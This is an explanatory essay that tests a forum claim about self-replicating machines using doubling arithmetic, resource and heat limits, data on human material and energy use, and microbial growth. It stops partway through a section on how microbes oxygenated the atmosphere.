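# Would self-replicating machines run out of resources as fast as humans do?

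## The claim and the arithmetic needed to test it

A self-replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself from the materials and energy around it. Examples include a bacterium, a robot that could build its own duplicate, and a set of factories that could build a second set. Since every copy can make more copies, a single self-replicator could in principle grow into a population of planetary size. Writers on nanotechnology (engineering with molecule-sized parts) have worried for decades about machines that would not stop copying themselves. They call the worst case grey goo, in which runaway nanorobots turn living matter into copies of themselves.

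In a Straight Dope message board thread titled *How likely is it that a Von Neumann machine destroys the Earth?*, one poster dismissed the worry, writing that the bots "wouldn't be much more effective than humans at changing the earth" and would "run out of resources just as quickly as we do". The poster made this remark in passing, without any calculation, in a post that goes on to call infection the simplest way for such machines to kill people. The intuition behind it is sound to the extent that nothing grows forever on a finite planet.

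But the remark combines three questions: how fast a replicator uses up resources, how far it gets before something stops it, and whether it stops soon enough to protect people. One machine might exhaust a small supply in a weekend and barely change the planet, while another might grow for centuries and remake the whole surface. Knowing a replicator's speed and extent isn't enough to tell what happens to people, who depend on crops, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, any of which could fail long before the replicator's own supplies do.

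### Von Neumann's lake of free parts

The thread's title refers to the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured on self-replicating machines in 1948 and 1949. He wanted to know what kind of logical organisation would let a machine reproduce itself. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes how von Neumann imagined a machine floating on an infinite lake among infinitely many loose parts, including switches, girders, cutters, welders, artificial muscles and sensors. The machine carries a tape that describes its construction. It catches a part, checks it against the tape, throws it back if it isn't needed, and joins the right parts one by one. When the new body is complete, the machine copies the tape and attaches the copy to its offspring.

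Von Neumann's machine first follows the tape as instructions, then copies it as data. One description is therefore enough, even though a machine that contained a full description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on without end.

According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), von Neumann left fuel and energy for later and died in 1957 before fully designing the physical machine. The version he worked out in detail exists on an abstract grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, where there is no matter to run out of. He showed that self-replication is logically possible, but his model assumed away the resource limits that the forum claim is about.

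Freitas and Merkle list four conditions for replicators to grow at full speed. They need plentiful materials, energy and information; somewhere for waste products and waste heat to go; room to place new machines and move them; and a death rate, from wear or enemies, low enough that they survive longer than they take to copy themselves. If any of these conditions fails, growth slows or stops.

Lack of space alone can end the doubling. Suppose six-sided factories stand on a plain and cannot move once built. Each can add a copy only on a free side, and the doubling ends after five generations because the inner factories are surrounded. From then on, only factories at the rim can build, and the population grows roughly with the square of the elapsed time, which is far slower than doubling. Starting with many factories spread far apart delays this slowdown, but the gaps between them eventually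 fill.

### Counting doublings

Suppose for now that all four conditions hold. A population that doubles at a steady interval grows exponentially, and the time it takes to get from one size to another is

time = doubling time × log₂(final mass / starting mass)

The logarithm to base 2 just counts doublings: log₂ of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

For a worked example, take two masses from Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a calculation for nanorobots that eat living matter. The simplest self-sufficient nanorobot he considers has about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kg. The carbon in all living things would make about 1.2×10¹⁵ kg of such machines. That second figure is the ceiling, the largest size the population can reach on the resources open to it. The ratio between the two masses is about 7×10³², and log₂ of that is 109. (Freitas himself counts about 76 replication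 times. He lets every finished component of a half-built machine start work at once, in which case the population multiplies by 2.718 in each replication time instead of by 2.)

With a doubling time of 20 minutes, which the fastest bacteria achieve, 109 doublings take 36 hours. With a doubling time of 25 years, close to the recent pace of growth in the world's electricity use, they take about 2,700 years. Growth reaches the same ceiling of 1.2×10¹⁵ kg in both cases.

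| Stage | Doublings | At 20 minutes each | At 25 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nanorobot to one kilogram | 59 | 20 hours | 1,500 years |
| One nanorobot to the ceiling | 109 | 36 hours | 2,700 years |
| A thousandth of the ceiling to the ceiling | 10 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 250 years |
| Extra time if the ceiling were ten times higher | 3.3 | 66 minutes | 83 years |

Taken literally, then, "just as quickly" can be true only of a replicator that doubles about as slowly as human industry does. A more charitable reading is that machines and humans would stop growing at the same level, though not necessarily at the same time. The doubling time doesn't affect whether that is true.

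The table also shows that exponential growth uses most of the stock near the end. More than half the run passes before the machines on Earth total a kilogram. Each doubling adds about as much as all the earlier growth combined (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 makes 15, and the next term is 16), so the last doubling uses half the stock. Ten doublings from the end, 99.9% of the stock remains, which leaves 250 years to respond to the slow replicator and an afternoon to respond to the fast one.

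Real populations rarely double at full speed up to the last moment. Ecologists usually model the slowdown with the logistic equation,

dN/dt = R × N × (1 − N/K)

where N is the number of replicators, R their unhindered growth rate and K the carrying capacity, which is another name for the ceiling. While N is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As N approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero, and the curve flattens into an S.

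This changes the dates less than one might expect. On the logistic curve, the population reaches half its ceiling at about the time unhindered doubling would have reached the full ceiling, and it reaches 99% about 6.6 doubling times later. For the 20-minute replicator, those last doubling times add a little over two hours.

### Stocks, flows and the scarcest input

The limit on resource use depends on whether the resource is a stock or a flow. A stock is a fixed amount that shrinks with use, such as oil or standing forest. A flow arrives at a fixed rate no matter how much is taken, and sunlight is the main example.

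Against steady growth, the size of a stock matters surprisingly little. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, work this out for energy. If yearly demand starts at D and grows at a rate r, a stock R lasts for

time = (1/r) × ln(rR/D + 1)

In the formula for how long a fuel lasts, the growth rate of demand divides the whole expression, while the stock appears inside a logarithm. Under sustained growth, even a far larger stock therefore adds relatively little time. The world's coal, oil, gas and uranium hold an estimated 644,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), and present energy demand is estimated at 633 exajoules a year. Fusing all the deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, in the oceans would yield 15.8 trillion exajoules, more than twenty million times as much as those fuels. At today's rate of use, the deuterium would last 25 billion years. If demand grows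 by 3% a year, it would last about 680 years, roughly six times as long as the 115 years or so for the other fuels. At 15% growth, it would run out in under 150 years.

The formula matters here because replicators could keep multiplying at a steady rate until something physical stopped them. It is useful even if demand does not grow at 15% for a century and a half, and Nachtrieb and Smith name rising energy prices as one thing likely to slow that growth.

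Flows limit growth differently from stocks. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 5.5 million exajoules a year, some 8,600 times present demand, so demand could double 13 times before reaching that limit. A population that lives on sunlight must stop growing by then, but it can stay at that size for as long as the Sun shines. A population that lives on a stock of fuel peaks while the fuel runs down, then collapses to whatever size the flows can support. Materials such as carbon and copper are also stocks, but a population can recycle them from its dead, so a shortage limits its size without causing a collapse.

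A replicator needs many inputs at once, and it stops when it runs short of the one that is scarcest relative to need. Carl Sprengel stated this rule for crops in 1840, and Justus von Liebig made it famous. For example, extra nitrogen does nothing for a field that lacks phosphorus. Freitas gives the example of plankton in the open ocean, which run short of iron while everything else is plentiful.

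The ceiling of 1.2×10¹⁵ kg for the nanorobots in the worked example assumes that carbon is the limiting resource, but sulfur could run out first and lower that ceiling. The diamond-like machine designs that Freitas examines contain between 3.65% and 8% sulfur by weight, while the human body, which he uses to represent living matter in general, contains about 0.2%. If the machines could get sulfur only from the world's 5×10¹⁵ kg of living matter, they would run out of it at a total mass between 1.2×10¹⁴ and 2.7×10¹⁴ kg, which is a tenth to a quarter of the carbon ceiling. Growth would end only two or three doublings early. Scarcity can also slow replication before then, and Freitas estimates that waiting for sulfur could lengthen the replication time by a factor of up to 41.

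He adds that soil and rock might supply what living matter lacks, and that a careful designer could choose a composition that avoids most shortages. The ceiling therefore depends on the replicator's design and location. This dependence can also serve as a safety measure. Another poster in the forum thread mentioned the idea of building replicators partly from rare elements, so that they cannot multiply where those elements are missing.

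### The Earth's heat balance

One limit applies to every replicator on the Earth's surface, whatever it feeds on. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Its temperature settles at the point where the radiation going out matches the power coming in:

P = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here P is the total power in watts and T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). R is the Earth's radius, so 4πR² is its surface area, 5.1×10¹⁴ square metres. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant σ is 5.67×10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, is the power the surface radiates as a fraction of what a perfect radiator would emit at the same temperature.

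Freitas puts in 1.75×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and an emissivity of 0.97, and the formula gives 281 K, or 8 °C. The true average is about 15 °C. The estimate comes this close partly by luck. Ignoring the roughly 30% of sunlight that the Earth reflects makes it too high, while leaving out the greenhouse gases that hold back outgoing heat makes it too low.

The useful number for testing replicators is the extra power that warms the planet by one degree. In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues estimate that each degree of warming makes the Earth radiate an additional 3.22 watts per square metre if nothing else changes. Over the whole surface, that is 1.6×10¹⁵ watts.

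But warming also lets the air hold more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melts bright ice to expose darker ground and water. These feedbacks lower the net figure to 1.16 watts per square metre, or about 6×10¹⁴ watts in all, with a very likely range of 2.6×10¹⁴ to 9.2×10¹⁴ watts. Once the climate has had time to respond, the same warming takes roughly a third of the power. That response takes decades to centuries, so the first figure is the better guide to a replicator that finishes within months, though it still ignores the time the oceans take to warm.

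Human waste heat is nowhere near either number. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from human changes to the atmosphere and land. Energy use would have to grow about 80-fold for its direct heating to add one degree without climate feedbacks, or 29-fold with them. A 29-fold increase is about five doublings, which would take more than a century at 25 years each and under two hours at 20 minutes each.

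Here too, the growth rate changes only the date at which a given level of warming is reached. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search*, calculate that using energy at a rate of about 2.2×10¹⁶ watts, or 12% of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, would cause 12 degrees of warming. Humanity would reach that rate in 2370 if energy use grew at 2% a year, and in 2290 if it grew at 2.6%. The wattage is calculated without feedbacks, which would lower it.

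Warming also depends on the power source. A replicator that burns a stock of fuel, such as wood or uranium, adds nearly all the energy it releases to the heat balance. One that runs on sunlight adds only the part that the surface would otherwise have reflected, because the rest would have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that perfectly black solar collectors would add about 30% of the power they gather, or less over less reflective ground. A solar-powered population can therefore use about three times as much power as a fuel-burning one, or more, for the same warming.

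The heat released also rules out the 36-hour run. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of nanorobot releases about 100 megajoules of heat. The last doubling adds 6×10¹⁴ kg, so completing it in 20 minutes would release heat at about 5×10¹⁹ watts, nearly 300 times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. The living matter would burn before the machines could consume it. Replicators that release this much heat would have to spread their last doublings over a much longer time, though there would still be enough carbon to reach the same 1.2×10¹⁵ kg.

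## How much humans have changed the Earth and used up

The forum claim compares self-replicating machines with humans, so testing it requires figures for humans. People and their industry together loosely count as a self-replicator, because parents raise children, steel mills supply the steel for new steel mills, and neither could multiply far without the other. Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues (2025) write in *Delineating the technosphere* that the Earth could support no more than a few million of its 8 billion people without buildings, machines and infrastructure. They also find that the growth of buildings, machines and infrastructure since 1900 fits an autocatalytic process, meaning one whose product speeds up its own production, as when excavators and trucks bring in the ore for more excavators and trucks.

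### The weight of human-made things

*Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) estimates the total mass of the solid objects that people have made and still use, based on yearly records of the materials that went into them. It leaves out demolished buildings, rubbish, and the earth that miners and builders only move. In 1900 the total was 35 billion tonnes, or 3% of the mass of all living things. By 2020 it was about 1.1 trillion tonnes, equal to the mass of all living things without their water. The year in which the two became equal is uncertain by six years either way. It would be 2013 if solid waste were counted, or 2037 if the water in living things were counted.

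Most of this mass is concrete and gravel. *Material and carbon implications of future mobility infrastructure expansion around the world* puts roads, railways and other transport infrastructure at 355 billion tonnes in 2024, about three quarters of it sand, gravel and crushed stone. Vehicles, ships and movable machinery make up less than 2% of the total, according to Galbraith and colleagues, but still weigh about as much as all the animals on Earth.

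Humans have built 1.1×10¹⁵ kg of material, close to the 1.2×10¹⁵ kg at which Freitas's nanorobots, or grey goo, would run out of living carbon. The nanorobots' limit may be lower, because Elhacham and colleagues put living matter, water included, at 2.2 trillion tonnes, less than half of what Freitas assumed. Humans built almost all of their total from rock, sand and clay, so the living world is still there, although people have roughly halved the mass of its plants since farming began, from about two trillion tonnes to one.

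Human-made mass has recently doubled about every 20 years. Builders and manufacturers now add 30 billion tonnes a year, a little under 3% of the total. At that rate, the mass would double in about 25 years. Growth peaked just after the Second World War at over 5% a year, enough to double the mass in 14 years. If everything humans have built were turned into concrete and spread evenly over the globe, it would form a layer about a millimetre thick.

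### Land and plant growth

A better measure of pressure on living things is the share of plant growth that people take. Ecologists compare the growth that would occur on land without human use, under the present climate, with the growth that remains for other species after harvest:

share taken = (potential growth − growth left after harvest) / potential growth

The human share of plant growth includes crops, timber and grazed grass, and the growth lost where a road or a poor pasture has replaced a forest. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, calculate that plants on land could fix 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon a year and that humans took 11.7 billion tonnes of this in 2020, or 19%. The share was 68% on cropland and 11% in managed forests.

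Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, estimated that in 2005 people took 25% of what land plants could grow, up from 13% in 1910. The lower figure of 19% in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* doesn't show that people now take less, because the two figures were calculated differently. Krausmann and colleagues also counted plants burned in fires that people started, while the data cube calculation uses a lower estimate of what cattle eat than earlier work did. An older figure of 40%, which *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* repeats, covers everything that humans use "directly or indirectly". Depending on the definition, people take between about a fifth and two fifths of what land plants could grow.

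The trend in how much plant growth humans take is clearer than the level. Measured in tonnes of carbon, the amount grew by 116% between 1910 and 2005, a doubling time of about 85 years. Over the same period the population almost quadrupled and economic output grew more than 17-fold. The take grew more slowly than either mainly because farmers raised yields, but also because coal and oil replaced firewood and tractors replaced draft animals that had needed fodder. Humans thus eased the pressure on plant growth, which renews itself, partly by using up a stock of fossil fuel. Krausmann and colleagues estimate that the human share of plant growth would reach only 27–29% by 2050 if efficiency kept improving as before, but 44% if the world turned back to plants for a large part of its energy.

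Human land use has less room to grow. Crops occupy 12% of the world's land outside Antarctica, grazing 36%, forestry 15% and built-up areas just over 1%, calculated from the areas that Matej and colleagues report. The remaining 36% is wilderness, some of it desert or ice. Cropland grew from 7 to 13 million square kilometres between 1910 and 2005, a rate that doubles it in a little over a century.

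### Materials and energy

Yearly extraction of all materials, including crops, fuels, ores and building stone, rose from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 106 billion, according to the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*. Extraction therefore doubled about every 30 years. The Panel expects it to rise by another 60% by 2060 on current policies. If that rise is measured from 2020, growth would slow to 1.2% a year, and extraction would take nearly 60 years to double.

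Recent growth is less certain. The UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* gives a 25% increase between 2015 and 2022, from 92.1 to 115.1 billion tonnes, a rate that would double the total every 22 years. But Medipol University's *Goal 12 • Responsible Consumption and Production*, which summarizes the same UN indicator, gives a 5.8% increase over the same period. The half-century average is therefore a safer guide than either figure.

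These totals don't include earth that people move but don't use. Galbraith and colleagues cite an estimate that machines move about 320 billion tonnes of rock and soil a year, about ten times as much as rivers, wind, glaciers and all other natural processes combined.

*The Anthropocene by the Numbers* (2021) puts human power use at 18 to 20 terawatts (a terawatt is 10¹² watts). Divided among 8 billion people, 20 terawatts is 2,500 watts each, about 25 times the power of a human body. Galbraith and colleagues compare human power use with the rate at which land plants store energy above ground, and find it is roughly half as large. If energy use grows by 2% or 2.6% a year, the rates Mullan and Haqq-Misra used in their warming calculation, it doubles every 35 or 27 years.

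The table compares each kind of use with a generous outer limit to show how much room it has to grow. No society could reach these limits, since people could hardly farm every desert and mountain range or turn all the ground beneath them into buildings. The limit for human-made mass is the mass of the kilometre-thick shell of air, water and soil in which life exists. *The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) puts this at about 10²¹ kg.

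| Human use | Present size | Doubling time | Outer limit | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant growth on land | 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year | 85 years | 62.3 billion tonnes a year | 2.4 |
| Cropland | 15.7 million km² | 105 years | 131.6 million km² (all land outside Antarctica) | 3 |
| Energy | 20 terawatts | 27–35 years | Sunlight, about 174,000 terawatts | 13 |
| Human-made mass | 1.1 trillion tonnes | 20–25 years | 10¹⁸ tonnes | 20 |

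Human use of resources grows slowest where the least remains available. Humans have kept expanding by shifting their demand from land and living things to minerals and fuels, which are far more plentiful.

### Why reserves grow while people mine them

Newspapers regularly report that the world has only a few decades of some metal left, usually by dividing the metal's reserves by one year's production. Reserves include only known deposits worth mining at today's prices. Resources also include deposits that could become worth mining later. Halloy and colleagues call reserves a "soft" limit, because it depends on technique and access, and contrast it with the "hard" limit of the total amount that exists.

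The limit set by reserves changes with prices and mining costs. If digging up and processing a tonne of rock costs $40 and copper sells for $10,000 a tonne, the rock must contain at least 40/10,000, or 0.4%, copper to cover that cost, ignoring losses. If the price doubles or the cost halves, the break-even grade falls to 0.2%, and known rock containing 0.2% to 0.4% copper becomes part of the reserves. Exploration also adds to reserves, but drilling costs money, and a company with 30 years of ore has little reason to look for ore it would mine in 60. Reserves can therefore rise in the same year that miners extract a record amount.

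The US Geological Survey first estimated the country's oil in 1909 and concluded that output would fall to zero by about 1935, according to an essay in Roots of Progress, a newsletter that argues for economic and technological growth. Drillers then found large fields in Oklahoma and Texas. Output declined for a time after the 1970s, but fracking and horizontal drilling reversed the fall, and in 2024 the country produced a record 4.8 billion barrels.

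Better techniques and higher prices add more of the Earth's oil and copper to the amount counted, but the total is fixed. The richest and most accessible deposits are usually added first. People have disagreed for more than 50 years about how long these additions can continue.

### The dispute over depletion

The best-known case for resource depletion is *The Limits to Growth*, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1972. The group's computer model, World3, links population, industry, farming, pollution and a finite stock of natural resources. In the model, industrial growth supports a larger population, which then demands more from industry. As the stock of resources shrinks, extraction takes up a growing share of machinery, until industry can no longer replace machines as they wear out.

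*Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) describes four scenarios. If historical trends continue, resource depletion ends growth in a collapse. If resources are doubled, pollution causes the collapse instead. Very fast technological progress prevents a collapse, but its rising cost eventually lowers industrial output. The population levels off at a high standard of living only if society's priorities change along with its technology.

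The economist William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that the group had not fitted its equations to economic data. Roots of Progress adds that World3 treats improvements in technology as one-time changes, although technology keeps improving. The model has still matched the record better than many critics expected. According to Guliyeva and colleagues, a 2008 study by Turner found that data for 1970 to 2000 closely followed the scenario in which trends continued unchanged. Herrington found that data up to 2020 best matched the scenarios with doubled resources and with fast technological progress. In 2024 Nebel and colleagues refitted 35 of the model's variables, and it still produced a collapse from resource depletion, with a later and higher peak than in the original.

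Guliyeva and colleagues go too far in concluding that later work has largely overturned the early criticism. One of Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios ends in a severe collapse and the other in a milder decline, so a good match during the years of growth cannot show what happens afterward. The comparisons also revealed errors in the direction the critics had predicted. When Pasqualino and colleagues checked the doubled-resources scenario against data for 1995 to 2012, they found that food production had risen with less damage to land than the model had projected.

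People who doubt warnings of depletion can point to many failed forecasts. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would exhaust its coal and lose its economic lead. In 1924 the geologist Ira Joralemon predicted that the world's copper would last "hardly a score of years". *The Limits to Growth* warned of a desperate shortage of farmland before 2000 if population growth and the land needed per person stayed the same. But cereal yields have doubled since 1972, reducing the land needed per person, and farmers have fed a much larger population with less than 10% more land.

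In the most famous test, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980 that five metals of Ehrlich's choice would be cheaper in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. All five fell in price while the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and Ehrlich paid. The bet is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because metal prices swing with booms and recessions, and Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods.

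Miners have used up the best copper ore. The copper content of mined ore fell from 12% or more in the 18th century to under 1% by the end of the 20th. A kilogram of copper takes about 8 kg of rock at 12% and 100 kg at 1%. According to Roots of Progress, miners now process 16 times as much rock per unit of copper as in 1900, but the price has stayed mostly flat because they have become about 16 times as efficient at doing so. The extra rock still means a larger mine and more waste for every tonne of metal.

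When shortages did come, people usually switched to something else. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, factory-made fertiliser replaced natural deposits, and plastic replaced ivory and tortoiseshell. Switching works only when a more plentiful substitute exists, and it does not guarantee that the economy uses less material overall. The Circularity Gap Report (2026) finds that economic output per tonne of material has barely improved over the past decade.

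### Nearly gone and barely touched

The resources people have come closest to exhausting are mostly living things. Hunters wiped out many of the largest land animals in prehistoric times, and the Romans apparently used up silphium, a plant they valued as a food and a medicine, in the first century BC. Farmers in some dry regions pump groundwater far faster than rain refills it, which turns a renewable supply into a finite one. Plenty of fossil fuels remain in the ground, but burning them has already changed the atmosphere enough to warm the planet. Of Freitas and Merkle's four conditions for full-speed growth, humans are closest to failing the one that requires somewhere for waste to go.

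People build mainly with the most common elements in the Earth's crust, and could keep doing so through many more doublings. *Atomic Building Blocks of Global Buildings* finds that oxygen, silicon, calcium, iron and aluminium make up about 89% of a typical building and about 91% of the crust.

Less common metals fall in between, and optimists can overstate how long they will last. Roots of Progress reassures readers that deposits of iron, copper, aluminium, nickel and lithium amount to almost 100 years of present use, or more. But a 100-year supply lasts only 46 years if use grows by 3% a year, according to Nachtrieb and Smith's formula for a stock under steady growth. The real outlook is better than that because estimates of deposits tend to rise and because used metal still exists, unlike burned fuel. So far people recover only part of that metal. Halloy and colleagues give a recycling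 rate of 24% for metals in the European Union. A much larger machine industry would face these shortages far sooner.

### What holds humans back

Material use in the richest countries has almost levelled off, which suggests that a lack of materials isn't what now limits human growth. If it were, those countries would be using as much as they could get and bidding up the price of the rest. The UN Statistics Division reports that direct material consumption rose by 3.4% in high-income countries between 2015 and 2022, compared with 35.9% in upper-middle-income countries. Part of this difference arises because rich countries import goods made from raw materials extracted elsewhere. The material footprint corrects for that by assigning materials to the final consumer. It is 23.3 tonnes per person a year in high-income countries and 23.8 in upper-middle-income ones, so material use doesn't keep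 climbing with wealth. People who could afford another house or a third car often spend the money on something else.

In the poorest countries, the material footprint is 3.1 tonnes per person a year. People there use so little because they lack the income and capital to buy the steel and cement available on the world market. Raising the whole world to the footprint of the high-income countries would take about 186 billion tonnes a year, or about 1.6 times present use.

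Industry depends on labour, which grows more slowly. People design, build, operate and repair the machines that make other machines, and the world's population grew by only 7.4% between 2015 and 2022, a pace that would double it in 68 years. A person also takes around two decades to raise and train. Industry has outgrown the population because each worker uses more machinery than before, but it still needs workers. People also don't put everything they produce into further growth. They use much of it for food, heating, roads and houses, so movable machinery is a small part of what they have built.

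Governments also choose to limit resource use by protecting forests, taxing fuels and refusing permits for mines. The International Resource Panel calculates that strong policies could make resource extraction peak by 2040 and hold it to 20% above the 2020 level by 2060, while the world economy keeps growing.

Halloy and colleagues would object that physics does constrain humans, because modern industry depends on fossil fuels that will run out, and sunlight is so diffuse that replacing one large power station takes 10 to 100 square kilometres of solar panels. Today's industry fails their standard, which is whether a society can last for thousands of years, but a system can fail that standard without being short of materials now.

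Using resources as fast as humans do therefore means using them slowly. Labour, wealth and what people want are the main limits on human consumption, which is still far below what the available materials would allow. Even if nothing else intervened, human energy use would take another 350 to 450 years at the assumed growth rate to equal the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

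## Bacteria, algae and mirror life

Most of what slows human industry doesn't affect bacteria. They need no labour or capital, no government limits their growth, and they turn most of what they take in into more bacteria. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, doubles every 20 minutes under the best conditions. Yet microbes haven't consumed the Earth in more than three billion years, which is the strongest natural evidence for the forum claim.

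An *E. coli* cell weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kg. If one cell and all its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh all living matter after 101 doublings, or 34 hours, and the Earth after 132 doublings, or 44 hours. In a litre of rich broth, growth ends after about 42 doublings, which take at least 14 hours and produce a few grams of bacteria. By then the cells have used up their food or oxygen, or fouled the broth with their own acids.

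### What stops a bacterium

Outside the laboratory, microbes usually run short of some other nutrient long before they run short of carbon. Ocean plankton contain on average about 106 atoms of carbon for every 16 of nitrogen and one of phosphorus. A litre of nutrient-rich deep seawater holds roughly 2,000 micromoles of dissolved carbon, 30 of nitrate and 2 of phosphate (a micromole is about 6×10¹⁷ molecules). Algae growing in that water would use up the nitrogen and nearly all the phosphorus after taking in about 200 micromoles of carbon, leaving about 90 percent of the carbon in the water.

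Air is 78% nitrogen, but most microbes can't use it in that form. Converting it takes a lot of energy, and the few microbes that can do so need extra iron for the enzyme involved.

Enemies matter as much as nutrients. A litre of surface seawater contains about a billion bacteria, and that number changes little from week to week even though the cells go on dividing. If each cell divides at a rate b and dies at a rate d, the population N changes by

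dN/dt = (b − d) × N

In the sea, the microbial death rate d is usually close to the birth rate b. Viruses that infect bacteria, called phages, kill an estimated fifth of the ocean's microbes each day, and single-celled predators eat a similar share. A phage drifts until it bumps into a suitable host, so the most common bacteria get the most infections. Microbes also compete for the same scarce nutrients, and some release antibiotics.

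Resource shortages therefore only partly explain why microbes haven't consumed the Earth. The rest of the explanation is their high death rate, which violates one of Freitas and Merkle's four conditions for full-speed growth. Other replicators cause most of those deaths, and a replicator without natural enemies would avoid them.

### Feeding iron to the ocean

Oceanographers have tested the rule of the limiting resource at sea. In large parts of the Southern Ocean and the Pacific, the surface water contains plenty of nitrate and phosphate but few algae. In the late 1980s John Martin proposed that the algae lacked iron, the example Freitas later used. Other oceanographers thought grazing animals or weak light kept the algae scarce. Adding iron to bottles of seawater made algae grow, but a bottle shuts out most of the larger animals that eat them, so only experiments in open water could settle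 the dispute.

In the IronEx II experiment of 1995, researchers spread about 450 kg of dissolved iron over some 70 square kilometres of the eastern equatorial Pacific, in three doses over a week. They also added an inert gas so they could track the patch as it drifted and compare it with the untreated water around it. Chlorophyll, the green pigment used to measure algae, rose more than 20-fold, and the algae used up about half the nitrate. Most of the growth came from diatoms, relatively large algae with glassy shells. The smallest algae increased much less, because the tiny animals that graze on them multiplied almost as fast. The bloom faded once the additions stopped and the iron ran out.

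Researchers ran about a dozen iron-fertilisation experiments in the ocean between 1993 and 2009. In several of them, something else limited growth once iron was no longer the scarcest input. In the Gulf of Alaska in 2002, diatoms bloomed until they ran short of the dissolved silica they need for their shells. In the LOHAFEX experiment of 2009, Indian and German scientists fertilised about 300 square kilometres of the South Atlantic where silica was already so scarce that diatoms could barely grow. Other algae doubled in two weeks, but then small crustaceans ate them as fast as they multiplied.

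Sprengel and Liebig's rule thus holds in the open sea. The experiments also show that a small amount of material can raise the limit on a population. Less than half a tonne of one element raised the level of algae 20-fold, which took just over four doublings.

### The energy cost of a copy

A replicator also needs energy to make each copy. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, report that many single-celled organisms make about 10⁻⁴ grams of cell per joule, or a kilogram for every 10 megajoules. They can roughly predict that figure from the strength of chemical bonds and the number of bonds a cell must form. Freitas assumes that a nanorobot takes ten times as much energy per kilogram to build.

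Even if growth took only this much energy, heat would prevent bacteria from continuing to double every 20 minutes, just as it would limit Freitas's nanorobots. If the bacteria kept up that pace, then in the last doubling before their dry mass matched that of all living things, they would give off heat at about 26 times the rate at which the Earth receives energy from sunlight.

For most microbes, the supply of energy sets the pace much earlier. The time needed to make a copy is

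time = dry mass / (yield × power)

where the yield is Mehta and Kondev's 10⁻⁴ grams per joule and the power is what remains after upkeep. An *E. coli* cell contains about 3×10⁻¹³ grams of dry matter, so a copy costs 3×10⁻⁹ joules. Doubling in 20 minutes takes 2.5×10⁻¹² watts. A dormant cell needs about 10⁻¹⁶ watts just to stay alive. If a cell had only that much again to spend on growth, it would need about a year to copy itself. Mehta and Kondev give doubling times that range from about ten minutes for the fastest bacteria to years for some that live in the rock beneath the deep sea.

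Some physicists have looked for a deeper connection between heat and growth. In 2013 Jeremy England derived a lower bound on the energy that a self-replicator must dissipate, or give up irreversibly, for each copy:

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which a copy falls back into exactly the ingredients that went into it. The entropy produced, Δs, measures the dissipation in units of kT, the typical energy of random molecular motion, which is about 4×10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The bound rests on the idea that the more often a process runs forward than backward, the more energy it must dissipate. England applied it to an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour and lasts about four years. The ratio of those times is 35,000, and its natural logarithm is 10.5, so each copy would have to dissipate at least 10.5 kT.

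This bound is often taken to mean that faster replicators must give off more heat per copy. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no such law can exist. He extends England's bound from a single replicator to a population of n:

σ ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n

The value of σ for one copy is fixed, but ln n grows without limit as the population does. A large enough population would break the inequality, so the assumptions behind it can't all be true. The faulty assumption is that replicators can both multiply and revert to their ingredients at constant rates per replicator. If a replicator helps to assemble its copy, the exact reverse of copying also needs a second replicator present, so its rate rises with the square of the population. When a real bacterium dies, it becomes debris rather than sugar and oxygen, so its death is a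 separate process from copying, and no universal rule connects the death rate to the heat of growth.

Even if England's bound held as people usually read it, it would hardly slow replication. Doubling the growth rate would add 0.69 kT to the energy needed for each copy, which is about a trillionth of what an *E. coli* cell already uses. The practical energy limits are how fast a replicator can obtain energy and how fast the planet can shed the heat.

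### How microbes filled the air with oxygen

Microbes remade the planet despite limits on their growth. In the forum thread *How likely is it that a Von Neumann machine destroys the Earth?*, one poster argued that we already live in a grey-goo world, since oxygen is a waste product of photosynthesis and living things laid down many of the rocks.

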